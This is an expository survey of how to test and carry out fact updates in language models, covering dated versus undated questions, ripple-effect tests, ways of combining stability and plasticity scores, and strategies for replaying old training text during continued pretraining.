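Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, want an updated model to give the new answer when someone wants the latest information, but also to keep the old answer, because it usually stays true of its own time. Testing this takes both dated and undated queries. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, define a dated query as one that names a year, and accept any answer that was correct at some point in that year. For an undated query, only the latest answer is correct.

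The difference matters most in the year of a change. Under the rule for dated queries, both Sunak and Starmer are correct answers to "Who was prime minister in 2024?", so a frozen model with no information about Starmer's government can answer "Sunak" and be marked correct. A question about the end of 2024 would test the update, and so would "Who is prime minister?" asked at that time. A test needs both dated and undated questions. When Zhao and Zhu trained models on invented biographies in chronological order, the models did well on recent answers but poorly on earlier years, and undated questions alone would not have revealed that loss.

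Undated questions are difficult for a model because an old answer may appear more often in its training text than the latest one, as *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) notes of American presidents. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) describes a related averaging effect, in which a model that has read, without dates, that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and that he plays for the Lakers may have little confidence in either. A model that answers an undated question wrongly may therefore have learned the new fact but not treated it as current. Adding a date to the question helps to distinguish this from a failure to learn the new fact.

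But adding a date can cause errors. *Carpe Diem* reports that scores fell sharply when "As of May 2023," was put in front of the questions. When the answer was a date, the models tended to repeat the one in the prompt. It is safer to put the year inside a natural question and try the wording on the base model first.

### Questions that use the fact

A model that can recite a fact may still fail to use it, so Li and Goyal tested for both. They invented plausible changes to 1,000 real people, companies, festivals and other subjects, and had GPT-4o write five news articles about each change. They then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on these articles mixed with real news. In one invented change, the Edinburgh International Science Festival dropped all private sponsors. A direct question is about the festival's sponsorship. An indirect question, such as "What events does Baillie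 Gifford still sponsor?", doesn't mention the festival. Baillie Gifford, an investment firm, had been one of the festival's sponsors, so a model that applies the change should not list the festival.

On the indirect questions, the models' answers reflected the new fact at most 3% of the time. This slightly overstates the failure, because an answer that correctly leaves out the festival counts as reflecting neither fact. Between 78% and 85% of answers still contained the old fact, which is better evidence of the failure. The test had only 60 questions, which the researchers wrote by hand because GPT-4o could not produce them reliably, but they chose subjects for which both trained models had answered the direct questions correctly. Even with the right passage in the prompt, a quarter of the answers reflected the old fact, so some of the failure is in reasoning rather than learning.

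The choice of wrong options also changes the result of a direct test. With Li and Goyal's own training method, Mistral-7B chose the new fact 71% of the time when the other three options were invented. When one of them was the old fact, it chose the new fact only 34.5% of the time and the old one 58% of the time. Leaving the old answer out of a multiple-choice test can therefore make an update look twice as successful as it was.

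### Consequences of a changed fact

If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league also changes, and probably his country of residence. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects and define them as all the facts a model must add, alter or delete to match the world after a change. The table below applies their six kinds of test to Starmer replacing Sunak in July 2024.

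| Kind of test | Question | Correct answer | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | What office does Keir Starmer hold? | Prime minister | Yes |
| Combining the change with a fact about the new answer | Where was the prime minister born? | London | Yes |
| Combining the change with a fact about another subject | Who leads the government of the country that Oxford is in? | Starmer | Yes |
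| Another name for the subject | Who is prime minister of Britain? | Starmer | Yes |
| Preservation of other valid answers | Which people other than Starmer have been prime minister? | Sunak, among others | No |
| Other relations of the same subject | What is the currency of the United Kingdom? | The pound | No |

The first four kinds of question measure plasticity, and the last two measure stability. "Where was the prime minister born?" is the easiest to misclassify, because a new prime minister changes the right answer even though nobody's birthplace has changed. Automatic labelling makes the same mistake when volunteers update one entry before another. If Wikidata has Messi's new club but still lists his old country of residence, TemporalWiki's program labels the residence "unchanged", and the test penalises a model that correctly inferred the new country from the new club.

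Cohen and colleagues used hand-written rules and sentence templates for 54 relations to generate about 19 to 27 test questions for each change. In a sample of 200 questions, all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical. However, the questions only cover facts within two links of the changed one, so they don't test whether changing the capital of France, for example, affects the model's figure for the population of Poland. To check such distant facts, the tester needs a set of unchanged facts drawn from the whole range of what the model knows.

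### A usable pair of test sets

1. **Labels.** Store every answer with its start and end dates, and label each fact by comparing the valid answers at t₀ and t₁. Score updated and new facts separately. Leave out facts whose dates are doubtful.
2. **Evidence.** For each changed fact, find a passage in the update's text that actually states it, and have a person check a sample of these matches.
3. **Wording.** Write natural questions, in at least two wordings each. For every updated fact, include an undated question about the present in the changed set and a dated question about the old answer in the unchanged set.
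4. **Old answers.** Record the old answer to every updated fact, offer it as an option in multiple-choice questions, and count how often the model still gives it.
5. **Use and consequences.** Score direct questions, indirect questions and ripple effects separately. Ask about a consequence only if the base model knows the linking fact, such as where Starmer was born.
6. **Base model.** Put every question to the base model before the update. Keep an unchanged fact only if the model answers it correctly, and an updated fact only if the model gives the old answer. If it gives no meaningful answer, the fact is new to that model, whatever the database indicates.

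Filtering a test by the base model's answers can remove a large part of it. Li and Goyal required each model to classify the old fact as true and the new one as false, which eliminated about 30% of their pairs. Cohen and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly before the change. For recent facts, this left 29% of the questions for GPT-2 and 55% for GPT-3. Because the remaining questions can differ between base models, a fair comparison requires using only the questions they share.

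Checking the base model only once also lets lucky guesses into the unchanged set. Suppose the model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40. It gets about 70 right, and those 70 become the unchanged set. If the tester shuffles the options and asks again, the model gets the 60 it knows and about a quarter of the 10 it guessed, or 62.5 out of 70. Its score drops from 100% to 89% without any update. Keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly twice, with the options in a different order, raises the expected score on a third attempt to 97%. The tester should still run the frozen base model on the finished set and measure forgetting from that score instead of from 100%.

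## Averaging the two scores into one

Testing an updated model on both sets of questions gives two scores, but candidate updates are easier to compare with one. In TemporalWiki, Jang and colleagues use the simplest solution, which is to average the model's perplexity on unchanged facts and its perplexity on changed facts. This gives stability and plasticity equal weight. Their results are from 2022 and use GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million weights, so they are mainly of historical interest as evidence about updating methods. They are still useful for studying the average, because the paper reports both scores alongside it.

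### Equal weights in TemporalWiki

The starting model had been trained on Wikipedia as of August 2021. Jang and colleagues tested six methods of updating it, each over four successive monthly updates. Two were ordinary training, one on each month's complete Wikipedia and the other on only the text that had changed. The other four trained on the changed text with some protection against forgetting. RecAdam penalises moving the weights away from their old values, and Mix-review mixes in text from August. LoRA and K-Adapter freeze the original weights and train small additions to them.

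Each cell below gives the average perplexity, followed in brackets by the perplexities on unchanged and changed facts. Lower is better.

| Method | Aug–Sept | Sept–Oct | Oct–Nov | Nov–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 375.49 (386.16 / 364.82) | 386.49 (356.66 / 416.32) | 385.53 (350.54 / 420.52) | 404.56 (357.37 / 451.74) |
| Complete Wikipedia | 369.95 (379.43 / 360.46) | 413.00 (388.85 / 437.15) | 360.20 (337.34 / 383.06) | 408.29 (381.11 / 435.47) |
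| New text only | 346.83 (409.31 / 284.34) | 373.21 (409.86 / 336.55) | 416.46 (465.20 / 367.72) | 378.42 (391.77 / 365.07) |
| RecAdam | 305.59 (358.10 / 253.07) | 341.38 (376.12 / 306.64) | 388.66 (439.14 / 338.17) | 378.58 (400.56 / 356.60) |
| Mix-review | 306.25 (337.59 / 274.91) | 387.71 (394.20 / 381.21) | 372.68 (375.85 / 369.50) | 318.72 (313.94 / 323.49) |
| LoRA | 359.75 (386.52 / 332.98) | 365.29 (359.54 / 371.03) | 386.73 (381.80 / 391.66) | 384.81 (361.42 / 408.19) |
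| K-Adapter | 318.93 (340.47 / 297.39) | 332.35 (326.53 / 338.16) | 328.86 (325.11 / 332.61) | 354.10 (333.53 / 374.67) |

In August–September, training only on new text improved the average from 375.49 to 346.83. The model got much better on changed facts (from 364.82 to 284.34) and somewhat worse on unchanged ones (from 386.16 to 409.31). In October–November, the same method made the average worse, at 416.46 compared with 385.53 without an update. The model still improved on changed facts and got worse on unchanged ones, but the loss was now about twice the gain. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the August–September update did no harm and that the October–November update taught the model nothing.

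Weighting every question equally looks as neutral as weighting the two sets equally. The August–September test has about four unchanged facts for every changed one, so weighting by question puts 80% of the weight on unchanged facts. The average is then 381.8 for no update and 383.8 for new text only, and the update no longer looks worthwhile.

Research on image classifiers that learn new classes has the same problem. *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning from an Open-Set Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that gets everything right on 60 old classes and nothing right on 5 new ones, yet has a pooled accuracy of 92.3%. *Class-Incremental Learning with Strong Pre-trained Models* (2022) proposes averaging within each group before averaging across groups, which prevents the larger group from dominating the score. TemporalWiki's equal weights have the same effect.

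### How easily the ranking changes

RecAdam has the best average for August–September, 305.59 against 306.25 for Mix-review. That is a difference of 0.2%, and the table gives no spread over repeated runs. RecAdam did better on changed facts and Mix-review on unchanged ones, so the order depends on the weights. If w is the weight on unchanged facts, the two methods tie when

358.10w + 253.07(1 − w) = 337.59w + 274.91(1 − w)

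which gives w = 0.516. Anyone who puts 52% of the weight on unchanged facts instead of 50% should prefer Mix-review.

The type of average can also change the ranking. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so averaging two losses is the same as taking the geometric mean of the perplexities (the square root of their product). In November–December, training only on new text scores slightly better than RecAdam by the arithmetic mean (378.42 to 378.58) but worse by the geometric mean (378.18 to 377.94). Using the geometric mean also raises the weight at which Mix-review overtakes RecAdam in August–September from 52% to 58%.

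A good reason to prefer the geometric scale here is that it is logarithmic, so every halving of perplexity counts the same. Each set's score is an arithmetic mean of the perplexities of individual facts, so a few facts with very high perplexity can dominate it. In a set of 100 facts, lowering one perplexity from 20,000 to 10,000 lowers the mean by 100, although the model knows that fact no better in any useful sense. Halving the perplexity of the other 99 facts from 40 to 20 lowers the mean by only about 20.

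Changing the measure reorders the methods further. After the brief training that adapted the models to the format, Jang and colleagues also scored their answers by F1, which measures how far an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. They report that the overall trend matched the perplexities. In August–September, however, RecAdam falls from first place by average perplexity to sixth of seven by average F1, below the model with no update (4.8 against 5.1 out of 100). Training only on new text rises from fourth to first, with 5.9. All these scores are so low that no model can have answered many questions correctly, which is a reason to distrust both rankings.

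The paper's text claims that, on changed facts, every protective method matched or beat training only on new text. The separate scores contradict this, because LoRA's perplexity on changed facts was 7% to 17% higher in all four months. LoRA still had the better average in September–October and October–November because it forgot less. RecAdam was the only protective method that did better on changed facts every time.

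### Measures for a sequence of tasks

Continual-learning research mostly uses accuracy, and it has several ways to summarise it. Let a(k, j) be the accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to k. After T tasks, the average accuracy is

A = (1/T) Σ a(T, j)

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, complained that most papers reported nothing else. They added backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on each earlier task since the model finished learning it:

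B = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [a(T, j) − a(j, j)], summed over j < T

A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means that later training helped. They also defined forward transfer, which compares a model's accuracy on a task before training on it with that of an untrained network. (The survey by Wang and colleagues instead uses the name for accuracy after training on the task minus that of a separate model trained on it alone.) They advised comparing models by average accuracy and using the transfer scores to choose between models with similar averages.

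Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that average accuracy reveals nothing about either forgetting or the failure to learn. They measured forgetting from the best accuracy the model ever had on a task:

F = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [max a(l, j) − a(T, j)], with the maximum over l < T

If accuracy on a task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and finally 0.5, forgetting is 0.3, the drop from the highest accuracy to the final one. Backward transfer is −0.2 because it compares the final accuracy with the initial 0.7, so it misses the temporary improvement. Intransigence measures the failure to learn and is defined as I = a* − a(T, T), where a(T, T) is the model's accuracy on the latest task, T, after training on it, and a* is the accuracy on that task of a reference model trained on all the data at once.

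F and B are both differences in accuracy, so a model that never learned much can score well because it has little to lose. Wang, Michel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning*, illustrate this with two learners, one with half the accuracy of the other throughout. The better learner forgets 12.5 points and the worse one 6.25. They therefore divide forgetting by the best earlier accuracy, and this relative forgetting is 42% for both learners.

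They also suggest that final accuracy is roughly at least the average accuracy just after learning multiplied by (1 − relative forgetting). This holds for each task separately but can fail for the averages. In their example, the product for the better learner is 20% × 0.58 = 11.6%, but its final accuracy is 10% because it forgot the most on the tasks it had learned best.

*Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey of image classifiers, uses average accuracy as its main measure because a falling score on old tasks need not mean forgetting. Old tasks get harder as classes are added, since the classifier has more labels to choose from. Something similar can happen with facts. After a model learns that Keir Starmer is prime minister, his name becomes a plausible wrong answer to "Who was prime minister in 2023?"

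### Ratios and harmonic means

For language models, Jang and colleagues had earlier proposed FUAR ("forgotten / (updated + acquired) ratio"). It divides the points lost on unchanged facts by the total points gained on updated and new facts, so lower is better. With plain training, their T5 model lost 11.28 points and gained 8.55 on updated facts and about 1.9 on new ones, a ratio of 1.08. Their best method, which added a small second encoder to the frozen one, scored 0.28.

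They interpret FUAR as the number of unchanged facts a model forgets for each changed fact it learns. But the ratio compares percentage points, and the test sets differ greatly in size. The model lost 11.28% of 17,474 questions, or about 1,970, and gained about 79 updated facts and 15 new ones. That is about 21 test answers lost for each one gained. The researchers chose the set sizes, so this isn't the true exchange rate either, but it shows that a FUAR of 1 doesn't mean one fact lost for each one learned.

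FUAR also doesn't measure the size of the update. A model that loses 10 points and gains 10 has the same ratio as one that loses 1 and gains 1. Any model that forgets nothing and learns a single fact gets a perfect zero. For a frozen model, the ratio's denominator is zero, which Jang and colleagues label "no gain" and treat as the worst possible result.

The harmonic mean avoids rewarding models that hardly learn. For stability S and plasticity P, it is 2SP/(S + P), and it is zero if either score is zero. Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025), in *SWE-Bench-CL*, a benchmark of 273 programming tasks in sequence, call this CL-F1 and add a weighted form:

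CL-Fβ = (1 + β²)SP / (β²P + S)

A β above 1 favours stability. The weight on stability is β²/(1 + β²), so β = 2 puts 80% of the weight there.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the harmonic mean. *Rethinking Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2024) argues that it has no clear physical meaning and overemphasises new classes. *Bias Mitigating Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) objects that high accuracy on old classes still raises it. Both criticisms are correct. When stability (S) is 0.9 and plasticity (P) is 0.3, a small gain in plasticity raises the harmonic mean nine times as much as an equal gain in stability, because the ratio of the two effects is (S/P)². When S = P, the two gains raise it equally. How much a forgotten fact lowers the harmonic mean therefore depends on the model's current scores.

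### Three updates under each measure

Let S be the share of unchanged facts known to the base model that the updated model still knows, and P the share of changed facts it has learned. The table compares the measures on a frozen model, a lopsided update that keeps most old facts but learns few changed ones, and an even update. Intransigence is calculated against a reference model that learns every changed fact. Scores relative to joint training (training on old and new data together) are calculated against a jointly trained model that keeps 95% of the unchanged facts and learns 80% of the changed ones.

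| Measure | Frozen (S = 1, P = 0) | Lopsided (S = 0.9, P = 0.3) | Even (S = 0.6, P = 0.6) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, (S + P)/2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| Backward transfer, S − 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 | Frozen |
| Forgetting, 1 − S | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Frozen |
| Intransigence, 1 − P | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Even |
| FUAR, (1 − S)/P | No gain | 0.33 | 0.67 | Lopsided |
| Harmonic mean (CL-F1) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Even |
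| CL-Fβ with β = 2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.60 | Lopsided |
| Average relative to joint training | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 | Even |

Each of the three ranks first under at least one measure. Backward transfer, forgetting and intransigence each cover only one side of the trade-off, so each is useful only when paired with a measure of the other side. The plain average gives half the maximum score to a model that has learned nothing, and it cannot distinguish between two very different updates.

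The same weight also has different effects in different formulas. The lopsided update overtakes the even one when the weight on stability exceeds 50% in an arithmetic mean, 63% in a geometric mean and 75% in a harmonic mean. Readers who know only that stability was weighted at 60% therefore can't reproduce a ranking, because they also need to know which mean was used.

### Choosing the zero and the maximum

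The frozen model scores zero for plasticity in the table because P counts only what the model learned from the update. Many published scores count everything the model gets right after the update, including what it already knew. In *AWARe*, Liao, Lv and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that answers questions about images. They took the harmonic mean of its accuracy on old tasks, relative to the base model, and its accuracy on the new task, relative to full fine-tuning. When the new task was answering questions about icons, the untouched model scored 44.9 because it already got 23% of the questions right. Full fine-tuning scored 0.4 because it had destroyed the old abilities. The 0.4 is fair, but the 44.9 counts prior knowledge as learning. If plasticity were measured as a gain, the untouched model would score zero.

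The same choice affects CL-F1 as Joshi and colleagues define it. They measure plasticity as the success rate on each task just after the agent has worked on it, and stability as 1 − F, where F is forgetting. An agent that never changes and solves 40% of tasks has a stability of 1 and a CL-F1 of 0.57. An agent that learns to solve 30% of tasks and then loses all of that ability has an F of only 0.3, so its stability is still 0.7.

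The combined score can also exceed 100, because full fine-tuning is not always an upper limit on how well a model learns the new task. When Liao and colleagues used photograph captioning as the new task, their method reached 126.5% of full fine-tuning's score while keeping 94.2% of the old performance. The harmonic mean was 108, which looks better than perfect even though the model had lost about 6% of its old ability.

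Another option is to divide by the score of a jointly trained reference model. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) normalises retention this way so that datasets of different difficulty can be compared. The method fails when the reference model performs poorly. *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* (2019) found an apparent improvement on one dataset, but the reference model scored at chance level there, so small random differences were enough to beat it.

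Harun and Kanan (2023), in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, compare each method with joint training on old data and with the best continual learner in the experiment on new data, and average over the whole course of training. Adding a method that does better on new data than the rest therefore lowers the plasticity scores of all the others.

Joint training is the wrong reference for updated facts because it can leave the outdated answer in place. If the base model is the reference, stability can be a proportion of its score, but plasticity should not be, because a small gain looks large when the starting score is near zero. T5's score on updated facts rose sixfold, from 1.62 to 10.17, but this was only about 9% of the possible gain, (10.17 − 1.62)/(100 − 1.62).

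### What the weights express

A weight is a judgement about how much a forgotten fact matters compared with an unlearned one, and it can come from how people use the model. Suppose a share u of their questions concern unchanged facts and a share v concern changed ones, and that a wrong answer costs c_u or c_v. The expected cost of errors is then u · c_u(1 − S) + v · c_v(1 − P), if the base model knew all the unchanged facts in question. Minimising this cost is the same as maximising an arithmetic mean in which the weight on stability is

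w = u · c_u / (u · c_u + v · c_v)

This is the best argument for the arithmetic mean, because errors add up and their total has a plain meaning that a harmonic mean lacks. It is also an argument against equal weights. If 95% of questions concern unchanged facts and all errors are equally harmful, the weight on unchanged facts, w, is 0.95. The frozen model then scores 0.95, the lopsided update 0.87 and the even one 0.60, so the owner should reject both updates. If an outdated answer does 20 times as much harm as another error, w falls to 0.49 and the even update scores highest by a small margin. The weight also falls the longer the owner waits to update, because more questions then concern facts that have changed.

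Joshi and colleagues offer a more elaborate composite with adjustable weights. They suggest a higher penalty for forgetting in safety-critical code and a higher reward for forward transfer in rapid prototyping. But the composite adds average accuracy, forgetting, backward transfer, learning speed and CL-Fβ, and one lost skill can worsen all of these except learning speed. Even with the forgetting penalty set to zero, forgetting could still lower the total through average accuracy, backward transfer and CL-Fβ, so the weights don't reflect the priorities their names suggest.

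Any weighted mean also lets enough learning make up for any loss of old knowledge. If some losses are unacceptable, perhaps because some of the old facts are drug doses, the model's owner should set a minimum for stability and compare plasticity only among the updates that meet it.

A single score is hard to avoid when a program has to choose among hundreds of training runs, and it is reasonable if someone fixes the formula and weights beforehand. But it hides the two separate scores, which are easy to report, from readers who may have other priorities. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that average accuracy mixes current learning, retention and interference, so it cannot show whether a model is losing its ability to learn. Some recent papers report the two scores separately. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) gives the gain on the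 current task and the average change on earlier tasks. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives separate rates of forgetting and learning, counted question by question. These rates show that two methods forgot little mainly because they had learned little.

### Plotting both scores

Plotting stability against plasticity often shows which update is better without any weights. One update dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. In TemporalWiki, K-Adapter has the lowest perplexity on both sets in October–November, and Mix-review does in November–December, so each is the best method for that period under any weights. In August–September, only RecAdam and Mix-review are undominated, and the choice between them depends on whether w is above 0.516. In September–October, the choice is between RecAdam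 and K-Adapter, and K-Adapter is better if w is above 0.39. The model with no update is dominated in all four periods.

A plot can also show a useful compromise that would never rank first by weighted arithmetic mean. Suppose three updates have stability and plasticity scores of (0.9, 0.3), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.58, 0.58). Neither of the first two beats the third on both scores. But the third's mean is 0.58 whatever the weights, and at least one of the others always has a mean of 0.6 or more.

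Most methods have a setting that trades one score for the other, so comparing methods at one setting each can mislead. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) varies the learning rate and records the loss on both the new data and the original training data, giving a curve for each pretrained model. If one model's curve lies entirely on the better side of another's, its advantage doesn't depend on a particular learning rate.

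Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues made such a comparison for facts in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught models with about 1.3 billion weights trivia facts and plotted accuracy on those facts against performance on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. They tried four learning rates for full fine-tuning, up to 36 combinations of settings for LoRA, and 12 for their own method, which changes only a few slots in a special memory layer. Their method learned more and forgot less. The number of settings tried cannot explain its lead over LoRA, which had up to three times as many chances of a good result.

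A more serious concern is that the model with the memory layer already performed better before the update, so a plot of final scores favors it. Plotting each model's change from its own base would remove this advantage. *TRACER* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, does something similar by subtracting a reference model's scores on both axes. It also plots every update on every dataset separately, with 20 points for each setting, so readers can see whether a good average comes from consistent results or a few exceptional ones.

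## Continuing training on new text: how much old text and how large a step

An owner who continues training a model on new text can adjust the balance between stability and plasticity by changing the share of old text in the training mix or the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Both controls are simple and leave the model's architecture unchanged.

### Mixing in old text

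Replay means mixing earlier training data, or data like it, into the new training data. The owner picks a replay share p, and the training program draws each passage from the old text with probability p and from the new text otherwise. On average, the model then trains on the loss

L = (1 − p) L_new + p L_old

For a small step, the old loss changes by about

−η [(1 − p)(g_old · g_new) + p |g_old|²]

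The second term always lowers the old loss. In the earlier example of a model with two weights, g_old was (2, 1) and g_new was (−1, 1), so the dot product is −1 and |g_old|² is 5. The old loss changes by η(1 − 6p), so it stops rising when p reaches 1/6, or about 17%. The new loss falls by η(2 − 3p). At p = 1/6 this is 1.5η, compared with 2η without replay, so the model learns the new text a quarter more slowly. If the model already predicts the old text well, g_old is close to zero and replay does almost nothing at first. Replay takes effect once the model has drifted enough that g_old is no longer close to zero.

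Replay also uses part of the training budget. Suppose the owner has a billion tokens of new text and enough compute to train on a billion tokens in total. At a replay share of 10%, the training run includes 900 million new tokens and 100 million old ones. At 50%, it includes 500 million of each, and half of the new text goes unused. Training on all the new text would take 1.11 billion tokens in total at a 10% share and 2 billion at 50%.

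For small updates, a tiny share may be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on up to 30 million tokens from a single domain, such as e-mails or scientific papers. They report that 1% of old text prevented forgetting. Their fitted formula is a little less generous. It predicts that the old loss rises by

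A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) N)^α + E

where D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of weights, and the other letters are constants for each domain. Replay thus has the same effect as a larger model. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so a share of 1% acts like a model 6.4 times as large and cuts the first term to about a quarter. For Wikipedia articles, it cuts that term only to about half. The formula also predicts more forgetting as D grows, and continued pretraining often uses billions of tokens.

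### Eleven years of monthly updates

In *TiC-LM*, Li and colleagues simulated updating a model every month from 2013 to 2024. They collected 114 web crawls and trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first crawl, dated May 2013. Then they updated it on the other 113 in order. In the longer runs, these updates used another 330 billion tokens, or about 2.9 billion a month.

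They compared two main replay rules. One gives half of each month's budget to old text. The other takes equal amounts from every month so far, so in month t the new text makes up only 1/t of the mix. By the last month under this rule, replay fills over 99% of the budget and the model trains on just 26 million new tokens.

They also varied the learning rate. In the basic schedule, it rises briefly to the same peak at the start of each month, then falls along a cosine curve. In the alternative, the peaks get lower over the years.

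The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was than that of a reference model trained from scratch on all the months together. The scores are averages over the whole series of updated models, each tested on months before its own cutoff and on its current month.

| Method | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| New text only, constant peaks | 8.5% | −1.1% |
| New text only, falling peaks | 6.0% | −0.2% |
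| Half old text, constant peaks | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Half old text, falling peaks | −0.2% | 1.6% |
| Equal amounts from every month, constant peaks | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.3% | 3.8% |

Lowering the peak learning rate with each update reduced forgetting somewhat, but replaying old text nearly eliminated it. Training on equal amounts of text from every month preserved old knowledge slightly better than fixing old text at half the mix, but it reduced new learning much more. Equal sampling might suit a model that will be updated ten times, but it scales badly to a hundred updates.

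Continued training with half old text and falling learning-rate peaks roughly matched periodic retraining when tested on older months and beat it on current ones. It used 440 billion tokens in total, while the seven retrained models used 2.6 times as many (1.16 trillion). The comparison on current months favors continued training because a model retrained every two years is often out of date. The token saving also depends on needing all the intermediate versions. The reference model took 220 billion tokens, so an owner who wanted only the 2024 model could have trained it from scratch with half as many.

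### Why the best share depends on the subject

Li and colleagues also tried five fixed shares in shorter runs of 220 billion tokens. They tested the models on web text and on documentation for two programming libraries, NumPy (numerical work) and PyTorch (neural networks). The figures are again excess perplexity over the reference model. The documentation columns cover versions older than the model being tested.

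| Replay share | Web text, older months | Web text, current month | NumPy | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 7.1% | 6.8% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 4.3% | 6.0% | 10.2% |
| 70% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 13.9% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 6.8% | 4.3% | 17.7% |

On web text, a replay share of 10% removes nearly half of the excess perplexity on older months, which was 7.5% without replay, and hardly affects performance on the current month. Raising the share above 50% brings almost no further improvement.

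Replay helps with NumPy and hurts with PyTorch. Li and colleagues explain this by how fast each subject changes. NumPy dates from 1995 and changes slowly, so old crawls contain a lot of text about it that is still correct. PyTorch came out in 2016, so replaying earlier crawls, which contain nothing about it, uses training budget that could have gone to relevant pages. The age of the useful text therefore seems to matter at least as much as the speed of change. On questions from online forums, replay similarly helps with mathematics and hurts with programming.

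Li and colleagues recommend making about half of the training text old text, as a compromise that does not do very badly anywhere. A model's owner who cares mostly about one fast-moving subject should use less old text.

### Choosing what to replay

Mixing in a fixed share of old text treats all of it alike, although some is in no danger of being forgotten. *When to Review* (2026) makes this objection and proposes scheduling reviews of each passage separately, as flashcard programs do with cards.

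Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, rank old and new passages together to fill each training batch. A new passage's score is its current loss minus its loss under a specialist model trained only on the new text, which estimates how much is left to learn. An old passage's score is its current loss minus its loss under the base model, which measures how much the model has forgotten. They score twice as many passages as they need and train on the top half. At the start, every old passage's score is zero because the model has not changed yet. The share of old passages rises automatically during training, and it reached 19% to 32% towards the end.

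They tested this on legal and German text, which is a change of subject or language instead of a change in facts. With a 12-billion-weight Nemotron model and legal text, their method learned as much as a fixed 10% share and cut the rise in loss on general text from 0.125 to 0.071. The advantage over a well-chosen fixed share was less clear. When they trained Qwen3.5-9B on German, the results were:

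| Method | Loss on German | Rise in loss on general text | Accuracy lost on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 points |
| Fixed 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 points |
| Replay on demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 points |

Both kinds of replay removed most of the damage, but the fixed share kept more of the test accuracy. The main benefit of the new method is that the owner does not have to train several models to find a good share, although someone has to train the specialist first. Using a smaller model can reduce the extra training. Thede and colleagues recorded the passages chosen with a 4-billion-weight model and used the same sequence to train a 35-billion-weight model. The results were close to those of a fixed 32% share.

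*FOREVER* (2026) reports the opposite timing for models that learn a series of separate tasks. Frequent replay early in each task, when the weights change most, worked better than evenly spaced or late replay. Thede and colleagues' method cannot schedule replay this early, because it reacts only to forgetting that has already happened. Nobody seems to have compared the two schedules on the same update.

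All these methods need old text. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes replay as the most direct remedy for forgetting, but cites storage costs and the privacy problems of keeping raw data. The original training text is also not public for most open models.

A model can generate a substitute for its original training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a clinical trial report. They then trained the model on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while penalising changes in its predictions on these passages. This almost eliminated forgetting on general-knowledge tests. Text from another model's pretraining data worked equally well with the same penalty. When they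 trained on that text with ordinary next-token prediction instead, the model forgot more than it did without any replay.

Replaying old text alongside new text can preserve outdated answers, a risk that these experiments do not measure. Replaying text generated by the base model carries the same risk. An owner could reduce it by removing passages that contradict the changed facts or by adding dates to those passages.

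### Six models trained on a newer web

Replay did less to preserve facts than to preserve web text in general. Li and colleagues tested their models on the proper nouns in unchanged Wikipedia passages. With falling learning-rate peaks, the excess perplexity on older months was 1.0% without replay and 0.7% when half the training text was old. Scores for a given month of Wikipedia were often highest years after the model had trained on that month's crawl, evidently because later crawls contained much of the same information.

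Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tested whether this kind of repetition alone is enough. They took six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and trained each one only on web pages crawled between its cutoff (August 2024 for Gemma, December 2023 for the others) and mid-2025. The main training set held 6 billion tokens from pages that a filter had rated highly educational. They did not deliberately add old text.

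They tested the models on Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions written from daily news, and split the questions at each model's cutoff. Their main measure was macro-F1, which averages a separate score for each possible answer, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the most common one. Five of the six models improved on both newer and older questions, with average gains of 4.3 and 2.7 points respectively, though Llama-3.1-8B's gain on older questions rounds to zero. The sixth model, Llama-3.2-1B, got worse on both.

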